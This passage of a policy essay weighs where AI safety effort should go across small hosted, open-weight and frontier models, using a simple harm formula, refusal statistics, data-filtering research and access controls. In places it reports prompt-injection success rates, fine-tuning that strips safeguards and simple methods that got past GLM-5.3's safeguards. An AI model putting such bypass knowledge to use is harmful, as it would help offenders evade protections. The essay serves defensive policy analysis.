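| Rule | Qwen in LAMEHUG | CopyCop's self-hosted Llama | Stolen access to Claude | A new dangerous ability at the frontier |
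|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Misses it | Misses it | Covers the developer if the model is large enough, but not the thief | Usually catches it |
| Capability tests | Probably miss it | Probably miss it | Can lead to stronger safeguards on the model | Catch it if testers look for it |
| Rules for large companies | Could cover Alibaba | Could cover Meta, but not the altered copy | Could cover Anthropic | Catch it if a large company built the model |
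| Duties on hosts and resellers | Could catch it | Miss it | Could catch it, except through criminal resellers | Miss it before release |
| Identity checks | Little effect if the credentials were stolen | No effect | Little effect | Limit who can use the ability |
| Laws on harmful uses | Apply if police can reach the offender | Apply only where the propaganda is illegal | Apply if police can reach the offender | Apply only after someone misuses it |

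## Where should safety effort go: small, open-weight or frontier models?

If most criminals use cheap models, it might seem that most safety effort should go into cheap models too. But a measure can cover a lot of misuse and still prevent little harm, because it rarely works or because the people it blocks soon find a substitute. A simple rule takes both problems into account:

*value of a measure = harm passing through the tier × share the measure blocks × share not displaced*

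The last term is the share of the blocked harm that criminals do not go on to cause with another model or method. The table applies the rule to one safety measure for each tier, using invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm.

| Tier | Harm | Share blocked | Share not displaced | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hosted models | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Open-weight models | 200 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 9 |
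| Frontier models | 50 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 14 |

Here the frontier measure prevents the most harm, although the least harm is done with frontier models. The measure for small hosted models does badly because four fifths of the harm it blocks happens anyway, for example through other companies' cheap chatbots. If several companies adopted the same safeguard at once, and the share of blocked harm that is not displaced rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the measure would prevent 18 units of harm, the most of the three. It overtakes the frontier measure when that share reaches about 0.47. Since nobody knows how often blocked users switch, either ranking could be right.

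The figure for frontier harm is even less certain. Suppose 40 of the 50 units are tail harm, meaning the expected harm from rare catastrophes. The frontier measure prevents only about 4 units if the tail estimate is ten times too high, and about 115 if it is ten times too low.

Cost can also change the ranking. If the frontier measure cost $14 million and the measure for small hosted models cost $3 million, the cheaper measure would prevent twice as much harm per dollar, even at the original value of 6.

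### Small hosted models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) requires stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under baseline protections called ASL-2, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first to get the ASL-3 protections, which are meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

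The gap between tiers has since narrowed. In October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Anthropic treats this small model as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It first took this precaution with Opus 4 and extended it to its small models about 17 months later.

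Haiku 5.5 also refuses many more harmful requests than Haiku 4.5 did. Anthropic gave its models 61 prohibited requests about hacking, ten times each, and 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. It ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products.

| Model | Harmful hacking requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
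| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 4.5 complied with a third of the hacking requests, and Haiku 5.5 with less than a sixth. Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than Opus 5.5 on both tests, so smaller Claude models no longer necessarily comply more often than larger ones. However, the improvement does little to stop offenders while they can still use Haiku 4.5.

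Stronger refusals didn't make Haiku 5.5 less helpful to honest users, which could have driven customers away. It helped with 98.9% of a matching set of permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5.

Automated filters add a larger percentage to the price of a cheap model than to that of an expensive one. A filter that costs $0.10 per million input tokens would add 10% to the price of Haiku 4.5 but about 1% to the price of Fable 5.2. A company can reduce this cost by checking in stages. In 2024, Anthropic described a possible system in which a small model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. If the scan costs $0.02 per million tokens, the stronger model's check costs $1, and 1% of the text needs that check, the average cost is $0.03 per million tokens.

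Anthropic still does less for its small models in some respects. It tested Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models. It also reserves its broadest biology safeguards, which restrict research that could be used for good or harm, for models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A researcher blocked by those safeguards could turn to Haiku 5.5, much as the bird-flu researcher ended up with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic considers Haiku 5.5 far less capable of helping to develop new weapons, so the displaced user should be able to do less harm. The rule therefore has to count displaced harm rather than displaced users, because counting users would make the stronger models' safeguards look less useful than they are.

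Extending weapons filters to every tier would do almost nothing to reduce fraud, and a filter strict enough to block scammers' ordinary messages would also block many honest customers. But imperfect safeguards can still be useful against novices, since Hughes and colleagues found that they frustrate many forum users.

Small models also need protection from attackers who never open an account but hide instructions in web pages or emails that someone else's agent will read. In tests of such attacks, the chance of success within 15 attempts was 83.2% against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Companies use small models for high-volume work such as browsing, so further improving their resistance would protect a lot of people without anyone having to work out which customers are criminals.

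### Open-weight models

AISI points out that a developer permanently loses control over a model's users once it publishes the weights. The model may still refuse some requests, but occasional refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro's hacking abilities. The most promising protections are therefore those built into the model before release.

One option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They removed the documents flagged by a keyword search, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to put harmless documents back in the final phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

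The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text in 10,000 training steps. The models were still substantially resistant to this retraining, and remained so more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training.

These results are encouraging, but the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, which is only a stand-in for the ability to help make a weapon. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Another kind of protection reduced this problem, but O'Brien and colleagues found no defence that withstood every combination of attacks.

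Developers may be able to improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a test case, filtering it out and also actively suppressing it during training, in models of up to one billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. It is unclear whether this result would hold for frontier open-weight models, which are hundreds of times larger. There is some reason for optimism, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering had a stronger effect on larger language models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

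Filtering doesn't always work, though. One version proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is a particularly hard case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

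Most of the known crimes involving open-weight models would be even harder to prevent by filtering. CopyCop's model rewrites news articles, and LAMEHUG's model writes one-line Windows commands. A developer can't remove those abilities without ruining the model for everyone else. Filtering could therefore block a meaningful share of the harm from biological weapons, but close to none of the harm from fraud or propaganda.

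*Position* (2026) objects on political grounds that alignment methods, including data filtering, are also useful for censorship, because they let a developer suppress any information it considers unwanted. People who support filtering out weapons knowledge therefore have good reason to want developers to publish what they remove.

**Resistance to modification.** Developers can also train a finished model to resist harmful changes, but these defences have a poor record. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, but Casper and colleagues found that the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests covering nine kinds of attack, which should make such claims easier to compare.

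Casper and colleagues also question whether even thousands of steps are much of an obstacle, since the computing might cost only tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text might be harder, but it is unclear how much harder. Even a small cost could deter petty fraudsters if they had to remove the protections themselves, but one skilled person can do it and publish the modified model for everyone else.

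**Testing before release.** *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, rather than by how it behaves on release. It also recommends comparing the model with existing tools, because a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. The acceptable level of dangerous capability should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer of a hosted model can still intervene.

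Few developers report using protections specific to open-weight models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. For six models, it mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in just a sentence or two, and for one, gpt-oss, it reported tests of harmful modification. None of the documentation mentioned training models to resist modification, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Developers may have taken precautions they did not describe, and the documentation doesn't show how much they spent, but it is a rough sign that little effort goes into these protections. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited incentives to develop them, which is a good argument for public funding.

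One of the ten was Zhipu's GLM-4.5, whose report mentioned none of these measures. A year later, Zhipu let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release in their framework, although three of its eight contributors work for Zhipu. The framework suggests full release for models with broadly acceptable risk, restricted or staged release for models with tolerable risk, and no release for the rest. Staged release gives the developer a chance to stop and defenders some warning. But simple methods still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards after its release, when Zhipu could no longer withdraw it.

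**Hosting sites.** A site that runs an open-weight model for its users can monitor requests and ban people, just as a company can with its own model. A site that only offers downloads can remove a model but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues regard such platforms as the main remaining place for identity checks and monitoring after a model's release. They also note that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

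Finding those copies is difficult. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that tracing every model's ancestry with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Checking the most downloaded models first would take much less work and would make the most accessible uncensored models harder to find. Skilled offenders could still exchange files privately, so this would mainly deter people who give up quickly.

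The case for action is strongest for sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also examined several image and video models because of their use in deepfakes, and only the developers of FLUX and Wan reported selecting training data with safety in mind. Developers of image generators could filter their training data, and hosting sites could remove versions adapted for abuse.

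### Frontier models

A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can decide who gets which abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic offers Mythos only through its security product and programmes for trusted users, with safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. This staged access lets defenders use an ability before the public can.

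Anthropic can also tighten the safeguards later, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection for models that could help with very severe harm:

- Access controls, including vetting of partners who need looser safeguards.
- Filters that check requests and answers as they happen.
- Slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards.
- A process for finding and fixing new ways around the safeguards.

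If each layer independently missed 30% of attacks, all four together would miss less than 1% (0.3 to the power of 4). But real layers are likely to share weaknesses. For example, a request that looks like ordinary biology research may get past all the filters, and a vetted user may be malicious.

Some researchers would separate the abilities more thoroughly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company could offer the public a model trained on filtered data, then add the missing material to that model at reasonable cost to make a fully capable version for trusted users. Getting around the public model's safeguards would then be less useful, since the model would lack the dangerous knowledge.

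Attackers can get around vetting by using customers' stolen keys. The security measures Anthropic outlined in 2024 don't solve this problem because they focus on Anthropic's own systems and the model's weights.

Companies could limit the damage by issuing keys that expire quickly, work only from approved networks and give access only to the models the customer needs. A key for an app that uses Haiku would then be useless to a thief who wanted Fable. Spending limits would also help. A $500 limit would have stopped the theft behind the software architect's $25,000 bill after 2% of the spending.

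These measures would inconvenience some customers, but they don't depend on recognising a malicious request. They are useful on every tier, although a stolen key does the most damage when it gives access to the strongest model. Thieves could look for keys from a less careful company, so the benefit again depends on whether competitors adopt the same measures.

### Three views on priorities

People who would prioritize frontier models argue that these models could cause the worst harms, and that restricting them gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. Suppose a new ability would cause 10 units of harm a month until defenders adapt a year after it first appears, for a total of 120 units. Delaying criminals' access by five months would prevent 50 of those units, even with no measures aimed at cheap models. A two-month delay would prevent only 20.

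This is a strong argument for biological weapons but a weak one for fraud, because restricting the next frontier model will not remove access to models that are already good enough for fraud.

The opposing view is that effort should go where misuse happens now. A safeguard on a frontier model does not help the victim of a fraudster who needed only a weaker one. Some measures for cheap models also cost little, especially when a company has already built them for a better model. But the amount of misuse on a tier is only the first term in the rule. Even if open-weight models account for most of the harm, refusals could be a poor use of money there because users can remove them.

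De Gregorio's proposal to control specific abilities would avoid a choice between whole tiers. He suggests exploring models whose core is open but whose most sensitive components require identity checks or a licence, though he admits this is technically difficult. He would also reward developers who test and document their models carefully, for instance with tax credits or protection from liability. These rewards might correct some of the weak incentives that Casper and colleagues describe, but only if developers gained more from them than they saved by skipping the tests.

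Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences, of which making models behave well is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on what models can do and how developers release them, and recommended more work on adapting to AI.

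The rule helps explain the appeal of this approach, because criminals can't get around such defences by switching models. A bank that delays suspicious transfers can stop a fraud whether the fraudster used Claude, Qwen or no model at all. In the opening example, the three tiers together account for 350 units of harm. If a defence blocked 5% of that, and a tenth of the blocked harm shifted to other crimes, it would prevent almost 16 units, more than any of the three original measures.

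Resilience has limits too. No single defence covers every crime. A delay on bank transfers, for example, does nothing about abuse imagery or a stolen database. Defences can also take years to put in place, as old unpatched software shows. For biological weapons, Tse and colleagues mention checks by companies that make DNA to order. These checks are worth having whichever model an attacker uses, but one careless supplier could undermine them. Society also can't rely on recovering from a pandemic the way a bank recovers from fraud.

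The best use of extra money therefore depends on the harm. For fraud, banks, telephone companies and police can probably prevent more than stricter refusals can, and AI companies can help most by coordinating their bans. For abuse imagery, the priority should be open-weight image generators and the sites that host them. For biological weapons, it makes sense to restrict frontier models and filter the training data of open-weight ones, even though there is no recorded case so far of a biological attack that used AI.
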